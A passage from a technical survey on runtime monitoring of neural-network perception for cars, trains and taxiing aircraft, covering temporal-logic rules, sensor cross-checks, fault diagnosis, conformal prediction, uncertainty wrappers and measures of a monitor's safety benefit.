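Robustness is easy to misread because it is not a probability and can mix units. A pedestrian 45 metres away gives a robustness of +15 even if the detector never reports them, because the rule doesn't apply beyond 30 metres. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library supports a variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs and assigns an infinite value when a rule is met only because it doesn't apply, so that engineers can recognise these cases.

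The rule also depends on later frames, so the monitor cannot evaluate frame 3 until it has received frame 6. The library therefore rewrites the rule in terms of past frames and delays the verdict. At 10 frames a second the delay is 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. Tolerating longer gaps would reduce false alarms but delay justified ones.

### Rules for whole scenes

STL works with a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects in a camera image changes from frame to frame. Timed quality temporal logic adds the phrase "for every object in the frame" and can refer back to an object's label or confidence at an earlier time. For example, the rule that no object may change its label is

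$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\;\Box\,\forall b.\;\big(b = a \Rightarrow C(b) = C(a)\big).$$

Here $\Box$ means "from now on", $a$ is any object in a frame at time $x$, $b$ is any object in that frame or a later one, and $C$ is the label. If $a$ and $b$ are the same tracked object, they must have the same label.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 to show how serious changing labels can be. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system kept changing its classification of her, so the car could not predict her path. The paper also shows a short street sequence in which a detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame and as a cyclist again in the fourth. A strict rule would raise an alarm at every such change, so engineers might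 require the right label in only four frames out of five. The project poster *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* relaxes a similar rule by also accepting a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' own language, spatio-temporal perception logic, adds geometry, including whether two boxes overlap. Under one of their rules, if an object detected with high confidence disappears in the next frame, away from the edges of the image, another object must be in a position to hide it. They applied this rule to the human-made labels of a well-known driving dataset and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of its 21 sequences. The rule can therefore find some of the labelling errors that distort test results without a second set of labels.

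Checking the rule took 47 seconds for 200 frames with up to 24 objects per frame, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues use their monitor on recordings. A monitor can check simpler rules fast enough for use in a moving vehicle. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) monitored a detector and a tracker in a driving simulator. One of their rules requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, the check took about 0.6 milliseconds per frame. They reported only computing times, so the experiment doesn't show how many detector errors the rules would catch.

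Other checks need only simple physics. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ as $1{,}000\,H/Z$ pixels tall. A pedestrian reported as 340 pixels tall at 20 metres would therefore be 6.8 metres tall, so the label, the box or the distance must be wrong. A pedestrian reported to have moved 5 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart would be running at 180 km/h. On the railway, an obstacle reported at 300 metres should still be detected at 250 metres unless it has moved off the track, which is possible for a cow but not for a boulder.

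Most of these checks depend on the tracker. If it swaps the identities of two people who cross paths, the monitor may report a jump or a changed label even though the detector made no mistake.

### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

He, Schumann and Yu use simulation to derive thresholds for such rules in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*. In their case study, a network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error, and a controller steers accordingly. The monitoring tool R2U2 checks temporal rules while the aircraft taxis. For example, a rule can allow the heading estimate to stay outside ±10 degrees for up to 2 seconds, or raise an alarm if it leaves that range more than three times within 20 seconds.

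A second tool, SYSAI, runs the system in a flight simulator from many starting positions and concentrates on cases near the boundary between success and failure. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, and about half stayed within 40 feet. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network had been trained on bright images, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow appeared in the picture.

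SYSAI placed a black square at different points in the image to simulate dirt on the lens. Many positions did no harm, and the risk was high only in certain areas, mainly near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore locates the dirt with a conventional algorithm, compares its position with a map of these areas, and raises an alarm only if a risky obstruction persists. A monitor that reacted to any spot would cause many needless alarms. Engineers would have to redo the map after retraining the network.

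A more basic limitation of the heading rules is that they check the network's own estimate. If the aircraft is 10 degrees off course and the network estimates 1 degree, the estimate passes. Only an independent measurement, such as satellite positioning, could reveal the error.

### Comparing two sensors

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues built an early monitor that compares sensors (*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, 2024). One network detects objects using a camera, and another uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor works in four steps.

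1. It calculates a region of interest around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and braking ability.
2. It removes all objects outside this region from both lists, along with detections that are too old.
3. It compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects, and matches two objects if every difference is below a threshold.
4. It reports "inconsistent" if any object has no match, and "consistent" otherwise.

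Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in a laboratory on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. In the first scene, only the lidar detected a wooden dummy, but the dummy was outside the region of interest, so the monitor correctly reported "consistent". When they moved the dummy inside the region and the camera still missed it, the monitor reported "inconsistent". In the third scene, both sensors detected a traffic light, and the monitor reported "consistent".

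Three static scenes show that the program works as designed, but they give no error rates. The two channels were also less independent than they look, because both used the same type of detector and took their distances from the same lidar. A wrong lidar distance would appear in both lists and still match.

### Finding the faulty module

A disagreement between a camera and a lidar shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) borrows a method from the 1960s for finding faulty processors in a computer. It represents each module as a point and each test of one module by another as an arrow. A test passes if the two outputs agree. Tests by a working module always give the right result, while tests by a faulty one may give either result.

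Suppose five modules form a ring in which each tests the next, and module 5 tests module 1. Only module 5's test of module 1 fails. If at most one module is faulty, it must be module 1, because module 4 would have detected a fault in module 5. But if two modules may be faulty, module 2 could be faulty as well, because only module 1 tests it, and a faulty module's test results are unreliable.

To identify up to $t$ faulty modules among $n$, a system needs at least

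$$n \ge 2t + 1$$

modules, and at least $t$ others must test each one. There is also a third, more technical condition on how the tests connect the modules. The ring has enough modules for $t = 2$ but too few tests. A camera and a lidar alone can't identify even one fault, since that takes three modules.

A follow-up paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022), extends the method to modules with different kinds of output and to tests that may be unreliable. One version looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. In simulator tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the monitors typically ran in less than 5 milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

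Choosing the smallest set of faults that explains a disagreement can lead to blaming the wrong module. If two camera networks both miss a grey boulder that the lidar detects, the smallest explanation is one faulty lidar. A train that then ignores the lidar is less safe than it would be with no diagnosis. For missed obstacles, it is safer to brake whenever any sensor detects something, although this causes more unnecessary stops, and to use the diagnosis mainly for repairs.

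### Errors that satisfy every rule

An obstacle that the detector misses from the first frame never reaches the tracker, so no rule about tracked objects applies to it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state that their example rules assume the detector always detects objects. One of their rules does reveal late detections. It requires that a car driving towards the vehicle was also present in the previous frame, so a car that first appears in the middle of the road 15 metres ahead would break it. But the alarm comes only once the detector has found the car, so it gives the vehicle no extra time to brake. The rule is more useful for searching recordings for late detections.

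Errors that stay the same over time are just as hard to catch. If a network mistakes an overturned trailer for part of the embankment in every frame, its output doesn't flicker or jump, so it satisfies every temporal rule. A second sensor helps with both kinds of error, provided that it detects the object.

Thick fog can prevent both the camera and the lidar from detecting the boulder. Both lists are then empty, and Aslam and colleagues' monitor treats two empty lists as consistent. Engineers could add a check for landmarks on the map. If the map shows a signal mast 300 metres ahead and neither sensor detects it, visibility is probably too poor to rule out other objects at that distance. Detecting the mast would not show that the way is clear, because the sensors could still miss a low, dark boulder.

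### What follows an alarm

To act on an alarm, systems usually combine a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify (here, the network), a simpler verified function as a fallback, and a switch between them. He and colleagues take this design from the aviation standard ASTM F3269. The switch passes on the network's output until the monitor detects a violation, then passes on the fallback's output instead. If the monitor always reacts in time and the fallback is safe from that point on, engineers do not need to prove that the network itself is safe.

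For perception, the first condition is hard to meet. A checker for a steering controller can measure how close the vehicle is to the edge of the road and intervene before the vehicle reaches it. A perception monitor has no such measurement, so the design protects only against the errors the monitor detects.

As a fallback for perception, He et al. suggest dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its last known position, speed and heading. If the heading is wrong by 2 degrees, the estimate is 3.5 metres off after 100 metres of taxiing. The aircraft can therefore rely on dead reckoning only briefly before it has to stop and contact a remote operator.

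The freight train's fallback is to brake, and whether that helps depends on when the alarm comes. With an assumed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train at 120 km/h needs about 800 metres to stop. If the alarm comes 500 metres before the boulder, the train still hits it at 73 km/h. A degraded mode, in which the train continues with reduced performance, can prevent the collision if it begins early enough. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, the train could run at up to 60 km/h, less a margin for reaction time, and still stop within the distance it can see. The monitor has to detect the fog before an obstacle appears, which is a good reason to combine output checks with monitors for weather and image quality.

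Fault diagnosis can help to choose the mode. If only the camera has failed, a car might continue slowly within the range of its lidar. If both sensors have failed, it has little choice but to stop.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Aslam and colleagues note that a car at high speed on a motorway may have no safe state immediately available, and that the most highly automated cars cannot count on a human to take over. Such a car has to keep driving on its remaining functions until it reaches a safe place, but they left the design of this reaction to future work. Even with a driver on board, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres if the driver needs 10 seconds to take over, and something other than the distrusted network has to guide it during that time. Engineers therefore need to work out which safe action would still be possible after an alarm in each situation in the operational design domain.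 If there is none, they have to lower the speed, add a sensor or exclude the situation.

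## Putting an error bound on each prediction

None of the monitors described so far comes with a stated error rate for the outputs it accepts. Conformal prediction partly supplies one. It replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Engineers can add it to any trained network without retraining. However, the probability is an average over all situations, and it depends on an assumption that data from a moving vehicle rarely satisfy.

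### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is split conformal prediction. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) apply it to railway signals in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*. The method has four steps.

1. Engineers choose a score that measures how wrong an answer is. For a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle, this could be the error in metres.
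2. They run the trained network on $n$ labelled examples that it was not trained on, and calculate the score for each.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of errors they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $q$.
4. In operation, the system outputs every answer that would score no worse than $q$.

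With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the rank is $1{,}000 \times 0.99 = 990$, so $q$ is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 12 metres, an estimate of 300 metres gives a range from 288 to 312 metres.

The range contains the true distance with probability at least 99% if the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every order of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The true distance lies inside the range whenever the new score is among the 990 lowest, which has probability 990/1,000. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which gets a larger $q$ and therefore wider ranges.

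For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the softmax probability of the right label. If $q$ is 0.7, the system outputs every label whose softmax probability is at least 0.3. When the network gives "obstacle" 0.35 and "no obstacle" 0.65, the system outputs both labels, and the train can treat that as an alarm and brake. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the runtime monitors that discard outputs that are too uncertain.

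### Margins around boxes

In object detection, the method enlarges each predicted box so that it is likely to contain the whole object. Suppose the true box extends 3 pixels beyond the predicted one on the left, 5 on the right and 1 at the bottom, and stops 2 pixels short of it at the top. The score is the largest of these, 5, because adding 5 pixels to every side would be just enough to cover the true box. Engineers calculate this score for every detected object in the calibration data, find $q$, and add $q$ pixels to each side of every box predicted in operation.

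They can also calculate a separate margin for each side. Because the box fails if any side does, they divide $\alpha$ by four (the Bonferroni correction). This is safe but usually makes the boxes larger than necessary. A third option is to make the margin a percentage of the box's width and height. This suits distant objects better, since 10 extra pixels are negligible on a nearby signal but could double the width of a distant one.

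Andéol and colleagues used 3,414 images from 41 videos of French railway lines, filmed from the driver's viewpoint. They aimed for 90% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole signal (90% coverage) and achieved between 92% and 100%, depending on the detector and the type of margin. On average, the margins made the sides of the boxes 1.33 to 1.96 times as long.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, did the same for runways. Their landing system crops the image to the detected box and then looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off two corners can make the aircraft's estimated position unreliable. The two detectors had benchmark scores of 97% and 98%, but these fell to about 1% when the box also had to contain the whole runway. Adding 7 to 12 pixels to each side of the box raised the scores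 to between 53% and 57%.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and image-dependent margins on road images in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. Their detector estimates its uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$ for each side of a box. They divide each calibration error by this estimate to obtain $q$, and use a margin of $q\,\hat\sigma(x)$ in operation. If $q$ is 2, a clearly visible car with an uncertainty of 3 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and a half-hidden one with an uncertainty of 10 pixels gets a margin of 20. On all three datasets, the image-dependent margins gave better overlap with the true boxes than fixed margins did, but coverage was a few points lower.

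| Test | Data | Target coverage | Achieved | Box size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signals, Andéol and colleagues | 3,414 images | 90% | 92–100% | Sides 1.33 to 1.96 times as long |
| Runways, Zouzou and colleagues | Test set of 2,315 images | 70% | 74–77% | Sides 1.11 to 1.16 times as long |
| Driving (KITTI), Ries and colleagues | 1,589 detections | 60% | 71–75% | IoU with true box 75–80% |
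| Driving (BDD), Ries and colleagues | 37,189 detections | 60% | 71–74% | IoU with true box 43–47% |
| Driving (CODA), Ries and colleagues | 4,931 detections | 60% | 69–72% | IoU with true box 45–51% |

The driving target is only 60% because Ries and colleagues allowed a 10% error on each of the four sides. Coverage exceeded the target in every test, partly because of the Bonferroni correction. But even the strictest target, 90%, lets one box in ten cut off part of the object, and stricter targets need larger boxes. When Ries and colleagues raised the target from 60% to 80% in a related test on KITTI, the IoU for fixed margins fell from 68% to 59%. Oversized boxes would also cause needless braking on a railway, since a box around a cow beside the line may extend onto the track.

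### Bounding the share of missed objects

A margin doesn't help when the detector draws no box around an object. In the railway test, the 90% target applies only to signals that the detector found with an IoU of at least 0.3, which can make a poor detector look good. One version of the YOLOv5 detector needed the smallest margins of all because the few boxes it reported were accurate. When Andéol and colleagues counted missed signals as errors too, this version's boxes had to be about 13 times as long on each side to meet the target.

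Conformal risk control extends the method from a simple hit or miss to any bounded loss, such as the share of objects missed in an image. Engineers choose a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, for example by lowering the detector's confidence threshold. With $L_i(\lambda)$ as the loss on calibration image $i$ and $B$ as the largest possible loss, they use the smallest $\lambda$ for which

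$$L_1(\lambda) + L_2(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B \;\le\; \alpha\,(n+1).$$

Adding $B$ treats the new image as if it had the largest possible loss. The expected loss on that image is then at most $\alpha$, if it comes from the same source as the calibration images and raising $\lambda$ never increases the loss. Suppose engineers have 999 calibration images and want the detector to miss at most 5% of the objects in an image on average. Since $B$ is 1, the losses on the 999 images can total at most $0.05 \times 1{,}000 - 1 = 49$. The engineers lower the confidence threshold until the total falls to 49 or less.

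Sometimes no setting is cautious enough to meet the error limit. Andéol and colleagues fixed the confidence threshold and adjusted only the margins. Two of their detectors, which had no further training on railway images, predicted no box in so many images with signals that even infinite margins could not meet the 10% limit.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) deal with this by calibrating the confidence threshold first, then the margins and the sets of possible labels. They used 2,500 everyday photographs for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They set a combined target of 10% for errors in location and label, and the best settings gave errors of between 8.3% and 10.0%. The system kept an average of 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss chosen for the first step.

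That first step only checks whether there are enough boxes. If the picture contains one boulder and the detector reports only a shadow beside the track, the number of boxes is right and the loss for this step is zero. The error appears in the next step, which requires the box nearest to the boulder to cover it. Neither step limits false detections, so engineers still have to check how often the more cautious setting would stop the train unnecessarily.

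### What the percentage applies to

Average coverage can hide a complete failure on the cases that matter most. Suppose that 0.5% of the calibration images contain an obstacle, and that a train's perception network confidently answers "no obstacle" every time. The network is right for 99.5% of the images and satisfies a 99% coverage guarantee, yet it never detects an obstacle. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately on images that contain obstacles.

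The same problem arises with any less common situation. If one encounter in ten happens at night, a range that fails to contain the true distance in 0.5% of daytime encounters and 5.5% of nighttime ones has an overall error rate of 1%. Children who make up 1% of the pedestrians could be outside the predicted range every time without breaking a 99% guarantee. Engineers would like the guarantee to hold for every individual image, but Andéol and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that this is impossible without further assumptions.

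The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.01$, about nine in ten of these sets would give a true coverage between 98.4% and 99.5%. An engineer has only one set, so the true coverage may be below 99%.

Video frames are not exchangeable. Their order carries information because frames from the same encounter resemble each other much more than frames from different encounters do. The railway study by Andéol and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping frames at least 5 seconds apart, but images from one line still share a camera and that day's weather. Calibrating on some of these images and testing on others therefore gives weak evidence about a new line. As in testing before release, it is safer to treat each encounter as one data point with a single score, such as the largest distance error before the last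 moment to brake.

The guarantee does not hold under distributional shift. If engineers calibrate in summer and fog makes the errors larger in November, a new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, and coverage can fall to any level. Peper and colleagues point out the same weakness in safety proofs that assume a bound on the perception error.

In the table, coverage stayed well above the target when Ries and colleagues trained a detector on BDD and tested it on CODA, a different dataset. This does not contradict the point above, because they split each dataset at random into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation, so the margins for CODA came from CODA images. The test shows that conformal prediction can correct for a network working in conditions it wasn't trained for, provided that engineers have labelled data from those conditions, which they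 would not have when a train runs into unexpected fog.

### One failure in a million

For a very small $\alpha$, the rank in step 3 can exceed the number of calibration examples. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the formula asks for the 1,000th smallest of 999 scores. The only output with the required coverage is then every possible answer, and a train that acted on it would never move. The method gives a useful output only if

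$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{n+1},$$

so a target of $10^{-6}$ needs 999,999 calibration examples. Risk control has the same limit when the largest loss is 1.

For an error rate of one in a million, conformal prediction needs about a third of the three million failure-free demands that the $3/n$ bound requires, but its guarantee is weaker. With 999,999 calibration examples, the threshold is the largest score in the set. The error rate is one in a million on average over many calibration sets, but about 37% of the sets would give a higher rate. To reduce that share to 5%, engineers need about three million examples, as in a test without failures. Conformal prediction therefore does not solve the shortage of data on rare failures. It is much more useful for moderate targets, such as a 99% margin on a distance or a bounding box.

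### Repairs and what they cost

Calibrating per group gives each group its own threshold, so the coverage holds separately for groups such as night-time scenes or pedestrians. Each group then needs enough calibration examples, at least 99 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and about a million for $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. The vehicle must also identify which group applies. This is simple for night and day, but for object classes it relies on the network's prediction, which may be wrong.

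*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) solves this by first producing a set of likely classes and then using the largest margin for any class in the set. Ries and colleagues tested this on KITTI, where the IoU fell from 75% to 68% with fixed margins and from 80% to 77% with adjustable ones. They didn't try it on the other two datasets because the classifier was less certain there and would have produced large sets of classes and excessive margins.

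Weighting is meant for a shift whose size is known. Each calibration example's weight is the frequency of its conditions in operation divided by their frequency in the calibration data. Suppose 1% of 999 calibration images are foggy, but 10% of images in operation will be. Each foggy image then has a weight of 10, and each clear one a weight of about 0.91. A new foggy image's own weight, 10 out of a total of about 1,009, also counts against the 1% error allowance and uses up almost all of it, so the margin has to be as large as the largest error in the calibration set.

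Weighting therefore reduces the effective amount of data, and it requires knowing the true frequencies. As with reweighted test results, it cannot make up for conditions missing from the data. The method also assumes that only the mix of images has changed. If the correct answer for the same image has changed, for example because the operator has changed which objects count as obstacles, the old scores no longer apply.

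Online adjustment needs no knowledge of the shift. After each prediction, the system finds out whether the true value was inside the range and changes the error level that it uses for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, an error lowers the level by 0.00495, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.00005. It takes 99 successes to cancel out one error, so the long-run share of errors approaches 1% however the data change.

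In exchange, engineers give up any guarantee about the next prediction. The errors may all occur on the first foggy morning. A system that gave a uselessly wide range 99 times and a wrong one the hundredth time would also satisfy the guarantee on the overall error rate. The system also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. This can work for the distance to a signal mast, which the system can check against the train's odometer when the train passes the mast. It doesn't work for missed obstacles, since a collision may be the only evidence of the error.

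### Calibrated confidence scores

Engineers can also try to correct the confidence score, so that about 90% of the detections with a score near 0.9 are right. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before applying softmax. For example, raw outputs of 4 and 0 give a score of 0.98 without scaling and 0.88 with $T = 2$. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples.

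Fitting those examples well does not guarantee a good fit on new ones, so a correction fitted in daylight may be wrong at night. A well-calibrated score may also not be useful. If a network is right 98% of the time and gives every detection a score of 0.98, the score is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate errors from correct detections.

A good uncertainty estimate can still improve other methods, as the adjustable margins for road images show. In that experiment, most of the improvement came even without calibrating the estimates. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway and gives an uncertainty for each. To reject faulty outputs, the paper adapts a check from satellite navigation that looks for inconsistent measurements. A point 5 pixels from where the others imply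 it should be is suspicious if its stated uncertainty is half a pixel, but normal if it is 4 pixels, so the check depends on well-calibrated uncertainties. It could also miss an error that affects all the points consistently, such as mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE take a more conventional statistical approach. Their uncertainty wrapper leaves the network's answer unchanged and adds an estimate of the probability that this answer is wrong in the present conditions. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) describe its use on traffic signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*.

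The main part of the wrapper is a decision tree, which sorts images by simple questions, such as whether it is dark and whether the lens is dirty. The developers build the tree so that the network has a similar error rate across the images in each final group, or leaf. They count the network's errors on separate calibration data and use the counts to calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each leaf. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current conditions and reports its bound. A second part estimates whether the network is outside its intended scope, using fixed limits, such as on the vehicle's location, or a measure of similarity to the development data, much like an out-of-distribution score.

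If a leaf has 2,000 calibration images and no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.35% at 99.9% confidence. With only 200 images and no errors, the bound is 3.4%, so the wrapper reports higher uncertainty when there is less evidence. High confidence matters because each leaf in the tree has its own bound. With 20 leaves at 95% confidence, about one bound could be expected to be too low.

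A wrapper resembles conformal calibration per group, except that it keeps the model's answer and varies the stated error rate, whereas conformal prediction fixes the error rate and varies the size of the answer. A wrapper's output is easier to use when a larger answer would make no sense, as with a speed limit sign. Experts can also read the tree and check whether its divisions are plausible. But a leaf's bound still applies only to the average error rate over everything in the leaf. If no sensor measures whether the lens is dirty, the tree cannot separate dirty lenses from clean ones.

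Groß and colleagues also deal with repeated images of one sign. Suppose the wrapper gives error probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 for three successive images. Multiplying them gives 0.0004, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest value gives 0.02 but tends to select an overconfident estimate. Taking the highest gives 0.2 and loses the benefit of three images. Their wrapper instead adds four facts about the series to the tree, including its length and the share of earlier answers that agree with the combined one. The calibration data determine how much weight agreement gets.

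Their data show how hard it is to get enough independent examples. The calibration set of 329,280 images came from only 392 recorded series of traffic signs. The researchers made 28 versions of each series with artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, and later kept 10 images from each series. A bound that treated all these images as independent would be too low, because a sign hard to read in one version is probably hard to read in the other 27.

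## Measuring whether a monitor makes the system safer

Adding a runtime monitor may not make a vehicle safer if the monitor raises most of its alarms on correct outputs, or raises them too late for the vehicle to brake. Engineers therefore have to test the perception component and the monitor together, counting both the errors the monitor catches and the correct outputs it rejects.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

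Researchers usually judge out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors by how well they separate familiar images from unusual ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues objected to this in *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023). As Dario and colleagues summarise the objection, unusual inputs are at best a rough proxy for errors.

Suppose a test set contains 900 familiar images and 100 unusual ones, and the network is wrong on 30 of each. A perfect OOD monitor flags all 100 unusual images and no others, so it scores perfectly on the usual benchmark. But it catches only half of the network's 60 errors, and 70 of its 100 alarms are for images the network got right.

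A monitor that catches errors caused by camera noise may not catch errors caused by unfamiliar objects. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to count the wrong predictions that a monitor catches for each kind of threat identified in the safety analysis.

### Three measures

Guérin and colleagues proposed three measures for this purpose in 2022. In the simple version that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all $n$ test images:

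$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{errors with an alarm}}{n}$$

$$\text{remaining hazard} = \frac{\text{errors without an alarm}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{correct outputs with an alarm}}{n}$$

The first two add up to the component's error rate, which does not depend on the monitor. If a published comparison tests several monitors on the same network and images, this sum should be the same for all of them.

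The measures work equally well for whole encounters. Suppose the freight train's perception component misses 4% of obstacles and the monitor catches 90% of these misses. The safety gain is 3.6% and the remaining hazard is 0.4%. The monitor cuts the hazard tenfold, but 0.4% is still more than 3,000 times the train's limit of 1.2 in a million. At two encounters a day, the train would have an undetected miss about every 125 days.

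To meet the limit, the monitor could leave at most 3 in 100,000 misses undetected. By the $3/n$ rule, engineers could support a claim that it does with 100,000 independent misses that all triggered an alarm. But a component that misses 4% of obstacles needs 2.5 million encounters to produce 100,000 misses, and engineers would need the same number of encounters to show that a component without a monitor meets the limit.

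False alarms are a separate problem. If the monitor raises one on 0.1% of frames, at 10 frames a second it raises 36 an hour, or 864 a day. It catches a real miss only once every two weeks, so a remote operator would receive about 12,000 false alarms for each justified one and would probably soon stop taking alarms seriously. False alarms often come in runs, so the operator may be interrupted less often than these figures suggest.

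The simple version of the measures counts a false alarm only as lost time, but the fallback can itself be dangerous. If one needless emergency stop in a million injured somebody, 36 such stops an hour would cause $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ injuries an hour. The full version can account for this harm because it gives every input a safety score and a mission score, then compares the averages with and without the monitor. Engineers can give more weight to a missed person than to a missed branch. They can also subtract the harm caused by needless braking, which may make the safety gain negative.

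### When the monitor and the network fail together

Multiplying 4% by 10% gives the right answer only if the monitor catches 90% of the misses that will occur in operation. Test misses may be easier to catch. Suppose 90% of encounters happen in clear weather, where the component misses 1% of obstacles, and 10% in fog, where it misses 31%. The overall miss rate is 4%, as before. The engineers measured the monitor's 90% in clear weather, but in fog it catches only 40% of misses. The remaining hazard is then

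$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.31 \times 0.6 = 0.0195,$$

or nearly five times the 0.4% they expected.

In general, let $m(s)$ be the miss rate in condition $s$, $u(s)$ the share of those misses that the monitor leaves undetected, and $q(s)$ how often the condition occurs. With $\bar m$ and $\bar u$ as averages over all encounters, the remaining hazard is

$$\sum_s q(s)\,m(s)\,u(s) = \bar m\,\bar u + \mathrm{Cov}(m,u).$$

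In the example, $\bar u$ is 0.15, so the product of the averages is 0.6%. The covariance adds 1.35 percentage points. The covariance is positive whenever the monitor tends to be weakest in conditions where the network is weakest.

A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the network because the two usually share something, such as the camera or the training images. Monitors that read the network's internal values also depend on its early layers, so errors in those layers affect both.

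### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared monitors for the operational design domain (ODD), for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and for out-of-model-scope inputs on the runway detector. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways. They kept all images of each runway in the same set because these images are so similar that a random split would have made the test too easy.

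An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images. (The recall that Dario and colleagues report, 78.1%, would imply at least 21.9%, since every image contains one runway. They do not explain the difference.)

They compared each monitor and each combination with having no monitor. Another useful baseline is a monitor that raises the same number of alarms on randomly chosen images. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the safety gain that this random monitor would achieve.

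| Monitors | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
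| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors. Their gains were nearly additive, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. However, random alarms would also produce nearly additive gains, and the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than random alarms. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the safety gain by 2.3 points and the availability cost by 10.8, which is what random alarms would have done. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

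Only the out-of-model-scope monitor, a box monitor on the layer before the output, was clearly better than chance on these images. It caught about twice as many errors as random alarms would have. The system still needs an ODD monitor because the claimed failure rate applies only inside the ODD.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so they tested only the OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors. The table shows the share of errors that each monitor caught and the share of correct outputs that it rejected, calculated from some of their results. A monitor that can recognise errors should reject a larger share of errors than of correct outputs.

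| Images | Detector's error rate | OOD monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected | Out-of-model-scope monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Severe brightening | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Severe defocus blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
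| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

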